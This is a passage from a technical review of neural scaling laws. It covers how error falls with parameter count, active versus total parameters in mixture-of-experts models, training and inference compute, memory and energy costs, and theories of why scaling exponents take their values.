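The constant c is the error floor, which the largest networks appeared to be approaching. The constant d flattens the curve at low compute, where even a network with almost no training gets some answers right by guessing. Between these ends, error followed an ordinary power law for more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The same form fitted runs on a smaller public collection with up to 13 million images.

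As in language models, the benefit of a larger network depended on the amount of training data, and vice versa. One of the smallest networks reached the same error rate however many images it trained on. Given ten labelled examples per class, a much larger network got no lower than 27 percent error after initial training on 30 million images, but reached 19 percent after initial training on more images. The largest networks still improved when the training set grew from 1 to 3 billion images.

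Large networks also learned more from each image. In the ten-example test, the small network needed nearly 100 times as many training images to match the large one. After further training on all of ImageNet, the factor was about 20. A plot of error against N at an equal number of images would therefore show a larger advantage for large networks in the ten-example test.

### Tasks where size makes little difference

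Charton (2023), in *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, trained Transformers to find the largest number that divides two integers. The inputs were random numbers up to a million, written as digits in a chosen base. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3 percent for a one-layer network with about 300,000 parameters and 93.4 percent for a network with 714 million. In base 31, accuracy was about 61 percent at every size.

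These plateaus arise from what a number's last digits show about its divisors. In base 30, they show whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number, just as a final 0 or 5 in base 10 shows divisibility by 5. The networks learned these tests and answered with the largest common divisor they could detect. Charton calculates that this method should be right for 94.1 percent of pairs. In base 31, the last digits show only divisibility by 31, so the networks nearly always answered 1, which is correct for about 61 percent of random pairs.

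Changing the training examples raised accuracy where adding parameters had not. When Charton included many more small numbers, accuracy rose to 97.2 percent in base 31 and from 84.7 to 97.6 percent in base 10. The flat curve of accuracy against N therefore reflected a limit on what the networks could learn from the original examples, not a limit on Transformers in general.

Networks of equal size can also differ widely in accuracy. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) compares several small networks on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of difficult Sudoku puzzles. Two of them have 5 million parameters each, yet the Tiny Recursive Model solves 79.5 percent of the puzzles and Equilibrium Reasoners solves 99.8 percent. Each network applies its weights repeatedly, but Equilibrium Reasoners uses about 500 times as much computation to solve the puzzles. The comparison is not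 perfectly controlled, because the score for Equilibrium Reasoners comes from its developers, while Davis and colleagues measured the Tiny Recursive Model using a public reproduction.

A four-layer Transformer with 800,000 parameters provides a cleaner test. It normally passes its internal state through those layers 16 times before producing an output, and solves 99.9 percent of the puzzles. With a single pass it solves 48 percent, and four times the training compute does not close the gap. The full system also guesses and backtracks when it cannot deduce the next step, so some of its accuracy comes from search. A 27-million-parameter network in the same comparison solves 55.4 percent.

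Memorising facts may depend more directly on parameter count. Sengupta and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 14 billion bits for a 7-billion-parameter network. Extra parameters would raise that limit, unlike extra passes through the same layers.

### Total and active parameters

Many large language models have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The total count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the weights used for one token.

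Suppose a layer of width u has the usual 4u² attention weights and eight experts of 8u² weights each, and uses two experts for each token. Ignoring the small router, the layer has 4u² + 8 × 8u² = 68u² parameters, of which 4u² + 2 × 8u² = 20u² are active for each token. Excluding embeddings, a model with 32 such layers of width 4,096 has 36.5 billion parameters, of which 10.7 billion are active for each token. Training adjusts all 36.5 billion because different tokens can use different experts.

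In the estimate C ≈ 6ND, N must be the active parameter count, because a token's unused experts do no arithmetic. Using the total would overstate this model's training compute 3.4-fold. But the active count omits the capacity the other experts add. If the experts work as intended, the model would look inefficient beside ordinary Transformers when plotted against total parameters, and unusually good when plotted against active parameters.

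Hoffmann and colleagues list two early mixture-of-experts models, Switch Transformer with 1.7 trillion total parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion, when the largest ordinary Transformer had 530 billion. They also describe a study in which adding experts helped less as the rest of the model grew. That study kept the number of training tokens fixed, so it may have underestimated how much experts help when there is more training data.

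Estimates of the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs still vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from earlier studies that these designs roughly halve the training compute needed for a given performance. Sengupta and colleagues report savings of up to 40-fold for designs with many small, well-chosen experts. No fixed conversion from total or active parameters to the size of an equivalent ordinary Transformer fits both figures, so a scaling curve for mixture-of-experts models needs at least the total parameter count, the active parameter count and the number of training tokens.

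## How do computation, memory and energy grow with parameter count?

A mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic than its total parameter count suggests, because it uses only some of its parameters for each input. A convolutional network does more, because it may use a single weight in thousands of multiplications per image. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in running time, memory use and electricity use.

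### How often each weight is used

A convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so it needs roughly parameters × height × width multiplications. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 256 input channels and 256 output channels needs 1.85 billion multiplications per image on a 56 × 56 grid and 116 million on a 14 × 14 grid. A fully connected layer with as many parameters would need about 590,000.

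This explains why ResNet-152 needs far more computation than AlexNet, although they have almost the same number of parameters. Ren and colleagues count 0.72 billion operations per image for AlexNet and 11.62 billion for ResNet-152, treating a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. That is 12 operations per parameter for AlexNet and 193 for ResNet-152. ResNet-18 has a fifth of AlexNet's parameters but needs 2.5 times as many operations.

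An LSTM uses each weight once per time step. Droppo and Elibol count u(8u + 5) multiplications per step for a layer of u units. At u = 512 that is 2.1 million, almost exactly the number of parameters. Their recordings contain 100 slices of sound per second, so ten seconds of speech takes 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion multiplications. The processor has to do these steps one after another.

A Transformer layer of width u needs about 12u² + 2n_ctx·u multiplications per token, where n_ctx is the number of tokens in the context. The first term is one multiplication per weight. The second comes from comparing a query with n_ctx keys and averaging n_ctx values, which take n_ctx·u multiplications each and use no weights. The two terms are equal when n_ctx = 6u, which is 3,072 tokens at width 512 and 24,576 at width 4,096. In longer contexts, these comparisons and averages take up most of the multiplications.

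| Layer | Parameters | Input | Multiplications | Multiplications per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, 3 × 3, 256 channels | 0.59 million | one image, 56 × 56 grid | 1.85 billion | 3,136 |
| LSTM, 512 units | 2.10 million | 1,000 time steps | 2.10 billion | 1,000 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 3.15 million | 1,000 tokens | 4.18 billion | 1,325 |

The Transformer row assumes that every token attends to all 1,000 tokens. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier ones, which halves the second term on average. Attention then increases the arithmetic by a fraction n_ctx/(12u), as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

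### Where C ≈ 6ND comes from

Most of a Transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying weight matrices by vectors. The forward pass takes two operations per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition.

The backward pass starts from the gradient g, which measures how the loss changes with each number in y, and calculates two products. Wᵀg carries the gradient back to the previous layer, and gxᵀ gives the gradient for the weights, which training sums over the tokens. Each product takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, so the backward pass takes four operations per weight. Adding the forward pass's two gives six, and multiplying by N weights and D tokens gives C ≈ 6ND.

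A network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. Running the trained network requires only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. Running it will have used as much compute as training once it has processed 60 billion tokens, three times as many as it was trained on.

The 6ND approximation fails when a network does much arithmetic that N does not reflect. In a Transformer with a width of 4,096, trained on texts of 128,000 tokens, attention adds 2.6 times the arithmetic of the weights, so 6ND gives just over a quarter of the true total. For ResNet-152, 6N is 0.36 billion operations per training image, but the actual figure is about 70 billion. If a network passes data through the same layers repeatedly, N has to include their parameters once for every pass. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of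 active parameters. The formula works well for LSTMs if D is the number of time steps.

### Memory

Each weight takes 4 bytes to store at 32-bit precision and 2 bytes at 16-bit. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models tested by Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *TokenPowerBench*, needs 810 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits. Each graphics processor (GPU) in their cluster has 94 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill more than eight GPUs. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves the memory they need, and in their tests it cut the energy per token by about 30 percent without changing the parameter count.

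Training needs much more memory than storing the weights. Training requires a gradient for every weight, and the common optimiser Adam also keeps two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. At 4 bytes each, the weight, gradient and two averages take 16 bytes per parameter. A network with 7 billion parameters then needs 112 gigabytes to train, compared with 14 gigabytes to store at 16 bits per weight.

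The backward pass also needs the activations, which are each layer's outputs from the forward pass. They take up more memory as the input gets longer, even if N stays the same. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Scaling Laws in Patchification* by cutting 224 × 224-pixel images into smaller and smaller patches, which gives the network more tokens without changing its layers. They compared a Vision Transformer with Adventurer, a network built from Mamba-2 layers.

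| Patch width in pixels | Tokens per image | Memory per image, Vision Transformer | GPU-hours per pass through ImageNet, Vision Transformer | Same, Adventurer | Accuracy, Adventurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 62 MB | 0.36 | 0.45 | 82.6% |
| 8 | 784 | 252 MB | 1.86 | 1.76 | 83.9% |
| 4 | 3,136 | 1.0 GB | 9.79 | 6.86 | 84.3% |
| 2 | 12,544 | 4.1 GB | 80 | 27 | 84.5% |
| 1 | 50,176 | 16.1 GB | 968 | 115 | 84.6% |

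From the first row to the last, the number of tokens rises 256-fold. Memory and Adventurer's training time rise by about the same factor, but the Vision Transformer's estimated training time rises nearly 2,700-fold because every token attends to every other. Halving the patch width once adds 1.3 points of accuracy and makes Adventurer's training take about four times as long. The remaining 0.7 points require another 65-fold increase in training time.

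While it generates text, a Transformer also needs memory for the keys and values of earlier tokens, called the KV cache. Attention usually runs as several parallel heads, and many recent models let groups of query heads share one set of keys and values. Each token adds 2 × layers × u × R numbers to the cache, where R is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of query heads.

Llama 3.1 8B and OPT-6.7B both have 32 layers of width 4,096, according to Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*. R is 1/4 for Llama and 1 for OPT, so at 16 bits each token takes 131 kilobytes in Llama's cache and 524 in OPT's, although OPT has fewer parameters. The paper cites a median prompt length of 68,000 tokens for models working as agents. A prompt that long would take 8.9 gigabytes in Llama's cache, so the caches for two such users would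 take more memory than the model's weights, which take 16 gigabytes.

### Accuracy, time and power in image classifiers

Canziani, Culurciello and Paszke (2016), in *An Analysis of Deep Neural Network Models for Practical Applications*, ran well-known ImageNet classifiers on a Jetson TX1, a small board for embedded computing. With batches of 16 images, the time per image rose linearly with the number of operations. At full load, every network drew about 11.8 watts above idle, with a standard deviation of 0.7 watts, so energy per image depended almost entirely on running time. The VGG networks took about a fifth of a second per image, which at that power is around 2.4 joules.

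Memory use followed parameter count more closely. It never fell below 200 megabytes, but for larger networks it rose by about 1.3 megabytes for each extra megabyte of weights.

Canziani and colleagues also found that the best accuracy available at a given speed fell in a straight line as the number of images per second rose. If t is the time per image, this means that

accuracy = A − B/t,

which is a hyperbola. Suppose A is 80 percent and a network taking 10 milliseconds scores 60 percent. Doubling the time to 20 milliseconds would raise accuracy to 70 percent, and doubling it again would raise it to 75. In terms of error, this is a power law in time with an exponent of 1 above a floor of 20 percent.

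Among a mixed group of network designs from 2012 to 2016, the best accuracies followed a hyperbola when plotted against running time. Running time was proportional to the number of operations, so the researchers concluded that accuracy depends on computation in the same way. Because the curve compares different designs, it is a poor guide to how accuracy changes when a single design grows. Later networks improved for longer than a hyperbola would allow. A hyperbola drawn through the published figures for EfficientNet-B0 and B2 levels off at 82.0 percent, but B4 reached 82.9 percent and B7 reached 84.3 percent.

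The relation between operations and time also depends on batch size. AlexNet processed images about three times as fast in batches of 64 as one at a time. Canziani and colleagues attribute this to its fully connected layers, which were poorly optimised for small batches. A likely reason is that fetching a weight from memory takes longer than multiplying by it, and with a batch of 64 the processor can use each fetched weight 64 times.

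### Speed and energy in language models

A language model generating text for a single user has the same problem as AlexNet processing a single image. To produce each token, it must fetch all its weights from memory, and it uses each one only once. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 45 milliseconds per token for a model with 32 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100. The weights occupy 64 gigabytes and this GPU can read about 2 terabytes per second, so fetching them takes about 32 of the 45 milliseconds.

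Spreading the model over four GPUs slowed generation to 54 milliseconds per token because the GPUs had to keep exchanging results. For long prompts, however, a second GPU reduced the time per output token by 27 percent, because the model can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also measured energy for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each processing 64 input tokens and generating 256. The energy in joules was close to 76.6 × P^0.91, where P is the number of parameters in billions, so doubling the parameter count multiplied energy by 1.88. A straight line, 28.2 + 57.7P, fitted about as well. The two formulas differ by 11 percent when extended to 70 billion parameters.

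Niu and colleagues found a much weaker dependence on size. From 1 to 70 billion parameters, the energy per token of Llama 3 models rose only 7.3-fold, which implies an exponent of 0.47. Energy therefore grew more slowly than parameter count, although Niu and colleagues describe it as growing faster. One possible reason for the gap between 0.47 and 0.91 is that Wang, Xiao and colleagues subtracted the GPU's idle power. Including the power that a server draws regardless of the model raises the measured energy of small models by a larger proportion, which lowers the exponent.

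Some published energy figures are calculated from an assumed relationship between energy and parameter count, so they can't be used to determine that relationship. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives 374 millijoules per output token for a model with 120 billion parameters, using a simplified estimate that assumes energy is proportional to parameter count.

Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues looked at what else besides size affects energy. They used measurements from 13 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which handled many requests at once. Qwen2 1.5B produced 49 tokens per joule and OPT-1.3B only 21, even though OPT is smaller. Their formula for the energy per output token is

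a·u²·n_layer·(n_in/n_out) + b·u·n_layer·R·(n_in + n_out/2) + c + d·u·n_layer,

where n_layer is the number of layers, n_in and n_out are the lengths of the prompt and the output, and a, b, c and d are fitted constants. The first term is the cost of reading the prompt, spread over the output tokens. The second is the cost of reading the KV cache, and the rest is a steady cost per token.

Excluding embeddings, N is roughly 12u²·n_layer, so the resources needed to process the prompt grow in proportion to N. Those needed for the cache grow more slowly, in proportion to u·n_layer. Doubling both width and depth multiplies N by 8 but u·n_layer by only 4. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues' formula predicted the energy use of a model left out of the fit with an average error of 13 percent. An earlier formula that described the model only by its parameter count had an error of 45 percent.

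Energy use also depends on how the work is divided into requests. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) reports that longer outputs can reduce the energy per token while increasing the energy per request. Comparing models therefore requires the same prompt length, output length and batch size for each.

A mixture-of-experts model's energy use can fall between what its active and total parameter counts suggest. In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), a Qwen 3 model with 30 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model, although it had about ten times fewer active parameters. A version with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active used more energy than the ordinary model because it needed more GPUs to hold its weights.

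*Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) compared OLMoE, which has 1.3 billion active parameters out of 6.9 billion, with the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B on a small Jetson board. The paper concludes that energy use on such devices tracks total parameters, but OLMoE used only 2.1 times as much energy per token as Llama while having 6.9 times as many total parameters.

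### Larger text models that did worse on a phone

Creus Castanyer, Martínez-Fernández and Franch (2021), in *Which Design Decisions in AI-enabled Mobile Applications Contribute to Greener AI?*, put image and text classifiers into phone apps. Every design used about 4 bytes of storage per parameter. An extra convolutional weight added about 3.5 times as much processor time as an extra fully connected one. Enlarging a text model's embedding table added no processor time, because the phone looks up only the rows it needs. Transformers had a higher baseline than LSTMs, at about 247 milliseconds per query compared with 117.

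The text models classified tweets, film reviews and product reviews as positive or negative. Models with more parameters were less accurate, whether the extra parameters were in the embeddings or elsewhere. However, each test set had only 25 inputs, so each answer was worth 4 percentage points. A model that is right 80 percent of the time could easily score from 64 to 96 percent.

The test inputs also came from outside the training collections, so larger models may have fit the training examples too closely. Among the image classifiers, larger networks did better on CIFAR-10 but worse on traffic signs, where the training photographs came from Germany and the test photographs from Spain. These results are too uncertain to show that size harms text classifiers, but they show that a larger app is not necessarily more accurate.

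### The cost of one more point of accuracy

If the reducible error follows a power law with exponent α, reducing it from r to s requires multiplying the parameter count N by (r/s)^(1/α), so halving it requires multiplying N by 2^(1/α). The table uses three exponents measured for image classifiers: 0.30 for the step from EfficientNet-B2 to B3, 0.156 for the whole ScaleCNN family, and 0.05 for the step from EfficientNet-B6 to B7.

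| Change in reducible error | α = 0.30 | α = 0.156 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 19% | N × 1.19 | N × 1.39 | N × 2.8 |
| 10% to 9% | N × 1.42 | N × 1.97 | N × 8.2 |
| 5% to 4% | N × 2.10 | N × 4.2 | N × 87 |
| Any value to half of it | N × 10 | N × 85 | N × 1.05 million |

Gaining one point of accuracy takes a larger increase in parameter count N when less error remains, and the size of that increase is very sensitive to the scaling exponent. If error falls as N^-0.05, halving it by adding parameters alone is impractical because it takes about a million times as many. Memory for the weights grows in proportion to N, but training compute can grow faster. For a Transformer, training compute C is about 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. If D has to grow in step with N, compute grows with the square of N, so a tenfold larger network takes 100 times as much compute to train.

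These three exponents describe the whole error rate, with no floor subtracted. If there is a floor, the table's rows apply only to the error above it. A classifier with an error rate of 8 percent and a floor of 3 percent has 5 points of reducible error, so lowering its error rate to 7 percent requires the same increase as the table's step from 5 to 4 percent.

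## Why does error fall roughly as a power of size, and does the architecture set the exponent?

The scaling exponent strongly affects how many more parameters a network needs to reduce its error. One explanation attributes the exponent to the number of dimensions in which the training data vary, and another to how much of the variation lies in rare or minor details. Both work well on artificial data, but neither has predicted how a large language model's loss falls with N. Experiments also show that architecture can change the exponent, especially when a network's structure matches the structure of its data.

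### Dividing a surface into pieces

Photographs of a single object may each contain thousands of pixel values yet differ only in camera angle, distance and lighting. They then lie on a surface whose number of dimensions, called its intrinsic dimension, d, is far smaller than the number of pixel values. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that networks learn such a surface and use extra parameters to divide it more finely.

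Suppose the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Cutting it into smaller cubes of side s gives s^(−d) of them, so N pieces have sides of length s = N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each piece, the remaining error comes from the curvature of the true function and is proportional to s². The mean squared error is then proportional to s⁴, so

reducible loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

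Cross-entropy has the same exponent, because when the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones, it exceeds its minimum by roughly the square of the error. Linear pieces are a natural choice because many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and so compute functions made of linear pieces. If each piece were constant instead, the exponent would be only 2/d.

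Halving s always cuts the loss 16-fold, but the number of pieces needed depends on d. It rises fourfold in two dimensions, which gives an exponent of 2, and about a millionfold in 20 dimensions, which gives an exponent of 0.2. This would also explain why power laws can hold over many orders of magnitude, since in 20 dimensions a millionfold increase in N only halves s.

The derivation assumes ample data, a smooth function, and parameters that work like N independently adjustable pieces. If the function has a simpler structure that the network can use, the loss falls faster, so 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent.

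To test the formula, Sharma and Kaplan needed to measure d separately from α. They recorded the activations in a trained network's last hidden layer for thousands of inputs, treated each input's activations as a point, and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than twice the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points, which is 25 percent in two dimensions and about 0.1 percent in ten.

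They trained "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension was close to 4/α throughout. They also summed the outputs of several teachers, each with its own inputs. A student can learn such a sum one part at a time, so its exponent α should depend on the dimension of the largest part rather than the total dimension.

| Function to learn | Measured dimension | 4/α |
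|---|---|---|
| One teacher with 3 inputs | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| One teacher with 6 inputs | 5.31 | 4.9 |
| Sum of two 3-input teachers | 5.52 | 2.46 |
| Sum of three 3-input teachers | 7.29 | 2.66 |
| Sum of a 3-input and a 6-input teacher | 7.86 | 5.76 |

The results on real data are less conclusive. For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the measured dimension was roughly 15 to 18 and matched 4/α well, although the networks were already overfitting. Trends on three other image datasets were less clear. For a GPT-2 language model with 117 million parameters, the measured dimension was above 90, while the exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan and colleagues gives 4/α ≈ 53. This satisfies the lower limit but does not predict the exponent. The method of measuring dimension also becomes unreliable above about 20, where it usually underestimates the dimension.

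The comparison looks worse for reducible loss, the quantity the derivation describes. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34, 4/α is only about 12.

### Adding up the tail of a spectrum

The second explanation starts with how variation is distributed within the data. Take the direction (a weighted combination of pixel values) along which a large set of images varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variances along these directions form the data's spectrum. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) notes that power-law spectra appear in natural images and in the internal representations of language models. In such a spectrum, the variance along the kth direction is proportional to k^(−β), with β greater than 1. This β is not the exponent for D used earlier.

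Suppose a network learns the first K directions perfectly and nothing about the rest. Its reducible loss is the sum of the remaining variances, which is close to an integral:

∫ from K to ∞ of k^(−β) dk = K^(−(β−1)) / (β−1).

If K grows as N^γ, the reducible loss falls as N^(−γ(β−1)). With β = 1.5, for example, the first 100 directions leave 7.6 percent of the variance unexplained and the first 10,000 leave 0.77 percent. If K is proportional to N, the scaling exponent is therefore 0.5.

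In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for separate patterns that occur with different frequencies. They assume that the network learns common patterns before rare ones and that the patterns do not interact. In their account, β comes from the data, and γ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. They assume that K is a power of N and do not derive this relationship for any real network.

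Their account also covers training-set size. A pattern with frequency k^(−β) is likely to appear in D examples only if D × k^(−β) is at least about 1. The number of patterns the network can learn then grows as D^(1/β), and the loss falls as D^(−(β−1)/β). A pair of measured exponents therefore determines β and γ. The values from Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 for N and 0.28 for D, give β = 1.39 and γ = 0.87. Those from Kaplan and colleagues, 0.076 and 0.103, give β = 1.11 and γ = 0.66, although they were fitted without a floor. The account allows both pairs, so without a separate measurement of γ, the formula can fit two conflicting studies of the same kind of network.

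Most tests of the spectral account use simplified models. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (2024) finds a power law when a network can learn only the leading directions, but the researchers imposed that limit. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) shows that the error of a plain linear model does not follow a power law in its number of features. A power law appears only when the model's features are distinct from the hidden features that generate the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the spectral account as a toy model and does not claim that language models learn one direction at a time.

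### Power laws without power laws in the data

Error can fall as a power of size even when the data contain no power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer Transformers on random walks through a graph of 8,192 linked points (nodes). Every pair of nodes had the same chance of a link, which gave each node about 13 neighbours on average. Each step of the walk went to a random neighbour, and the Transformer had to predict the next node. Neither the number of links per node nor the spectrum of this graph follows a power law.

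Loss above a floor still fell as a power of N, with an average exponent of 1.03. The power-law fits had about a seventh of the squared error of the best exponential curves. Barkeshli and colleagues then moved towards real language in stages, training first on text from simple statistical models and later on web pages.

| Training data | Estimated floor | Exponent for N | Exponent for D |
|---|---|---|---|
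| Random walks, 8,192 nodes | – | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text in which each token depends only on the one before | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer Transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer Transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

N includes embeddings. Every fit includes a floor, because omitting the floor nearly halved the exponent for the Pythia family of language models. With the architecture fixed, changing the data across the four kinds of text halved the exponent for N but barely changed the exponent for D. This is good evidence that the data influence the exponent for N.

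The result weakens the claim that scaling laws must come from power laws in the data, but it does not show where the scaling law for language comes from. Sharma and Kaplan's account doesn't obviously apply, since the walks are sequences of separate tokens with no evident smooth surface. The complexity of the data does not fully explain the exponent, because a smaller graph of about 1,000 nodes gave a lower one, 0.67. An exponential curve is only one alternative to a power law. On a finite graph, the improvement must end once a network has learned every node's neighbours.

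### An exponent calculated from language

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) use real text to derive a scaling law for training-set size. They estimate how far back a language model can learn to look, given D training tokens. In the texts they studied, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−b). Random error in measuring correlations from D tokens is proportional to D^(−1/2), and a correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this error. The useful context therefore grows as D^(1/(2b)).

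The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−g), where n is now the number of earlier tokens the model can use. Substituting the useful context for n gives

reducible loss ∝ D^(−g/(2b)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured g as 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents agreed well with the losses of GPT-2-style and Llama-style Transformers trained on each collection, especially with long contexts. The formula has no adjustable constants, but the researchers needed trained networks to estimate g, because long contexts are too varied to count directly.

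This exponent describes how loss falls with D when the network is large enough not to limit the loss, so it cannot predict the effect of adding parameters. The exponent also depends partly on architecture. The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use the context within its reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

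One architecture can improve on another by lowering the whole curve by a constant factor, which reduces A in the power law A N^(−α), or by raising α, which makes the curve steeper. The table gives reducible loss for three invented designs with the same floor.

| N | Baseline, α = 0.30 | Loss 20% lower, α = 0.30 | Same starting loss, α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.000 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
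| 100 million | 0.251 | 0.201 | 0.200 |
| 10 billion | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.040 |

The design with the lower curve has 20 percent less reducible loss than the baseline at every size, so the baseline always needs (1/0.8)^(1/0.30), or 2.1, times as many parameters to match it. The steeper design has no advantage at 1 million parameters, but the baseline needs 2.2 times as many to match it at 100 million and 4.6 times as many at 10 billion. Only a change in slope makes the relative advantage grow. The absolute gaps in loss eventually shrink in both cases because all three curves approach the same floor.

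A design whose loss falls faster with size can still start out worse. If its exponent were 0.05 larger than the baseline's but its loss were 25 percent higher at 1 million parameters, it would catch up only at about 87 million. A comparison of smaller networks would therefore favour the baseline, even though it is worse at large sizes. Measuring the exponents requires a wide range of sizes, because a difference of 0.05 changes the ratio of the two losses by only 12 percent over a tenfold range.

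### Does the architecture change the slope?

Sharma and Kaplan expected architecture to have little effect on the exponent, except where it changes the dimension of the surface the network learns. They pointed out that LSTMs and Transformers seemed to scale alike in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. Later fits against compute, however, gave different exponents for the two. Sharma and Kaplan left their prediction about architecture for future work in the journal version of their paper, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (2022).

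Their CIFAR-10 figures suggest that the exception could be important. Other researchers, using more powerful networks on the same images, had found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8. Sharma and Kaplan's simple networks had about twice that dimension and about half the exponent. Both results fit 4/d, but the images alone did not determine d.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues compared ten text architectures by training more than 100 networks with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. In the main comparison, every network trained for 524,288 steps on the same web text. For five of the architectures, the table gives the cross-entropy loss and the slope of a straight line that Tay and colleagues fitted to performance against N. A higher slope means faster improvement, but these slopes are not power-law exponents.

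| Architecture | 16–19 million | 60–79 million | 210–233 million | 0.7–1.0 billion | 2.2–2.9 billion | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 | 0.47 |
| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 0.42 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.50 | 2.10 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 0.26 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – | 0.24 |

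The Evolved Transformer, whose layout came from an automated search, has the lowest loss of the five at the smallest size, but only by 0.02 and with slightly more parameters than the ordinary Transformer. The ordinary Transformer has the lowest loss at every larger size. The ranking reverses more clearly between lightweight convolution and MLP-Mixer, which reads the input without using convolution or attention to mix information across positions. Convolution's loss is 0.05 lower when both have 67 million parameters but 0.14 higher at the largest size.

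Performer, which approximates attention with less computation, also falls further behind the Transformer in relative terms as size increases. The losses from the smallest size to about 740 million parameters, with no floor subtracted, give exponents of 0.11 for the Transformer, 0.09 for lightweight convolution and 0.08 for Performer.

Tay and colleagues conclude that the ordinary Transformer generally scales best, but the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, has a higher slope against N, 0.56. With 283 million parameters it reaches a loss of 1.67, compared with 1.75 for the ordinary Transformer with 223 million, but it uses 2.4 times the arithmetic. Some designs mainly lower the loss and leave the slope about the same. A Transformer that blends several probability distributions at its output had a lower loss than the ordinary one at all five sizes, with a similar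 slope of 0.43.

Networks with lower loss did not always do better on other tasks. The largest MLP-Mixer had a lower loss than the largest convolutional network but scored 57.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the convolutional network scored 73.3. Some of the differences in slope may come from the set-up, since Tay and colleagues used the same optimiser and number of steps for every design at every size.

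### Matching the structure of the data

Slopes differ more when one architecture has a known property of the task built in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. A network with no built-in rotational symmetry had an exponent of 0.28 for N. Three designs that represent geometry in increasing detail had exponents of 0.39, 0.52 and 0.82. A hundredfold increase in N would divide the loss by 3.6 at the lowest exponent and by 44 at the highest.

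By contrast, training the first network with an extra penalty for violating the symmetry did not improve its exponent for compute. These were message-passing networks, in which atoms exchange information with their neighbours. *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (2025) finds a similar gap between a Transformer and EquiformerV2, which has rotational symmetry built in. On the same 100,000 samples, the exponent for N was 0.120 for the Transformer and 0.383 for EquiformerV2.

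Sharma and Kaplan's theory could explain a change of this kind if symmetry reduced d, but a simple count of dimensions gives far too small an effect. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, calculate that ignoring a molecule's position and orientation removes six dimensions and raises the exponent by a fraction of 6/(d − 6). Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecules have 27 atoms on average, or 81 coordinates, so the exponent should rise by 8 percent, but the measured exponent almost tripled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also doubt that fewer dimensions can account for the whole effect. The dimension inside each trained network might differ by more than this count suggests, and measuring it would test the explanation directly.

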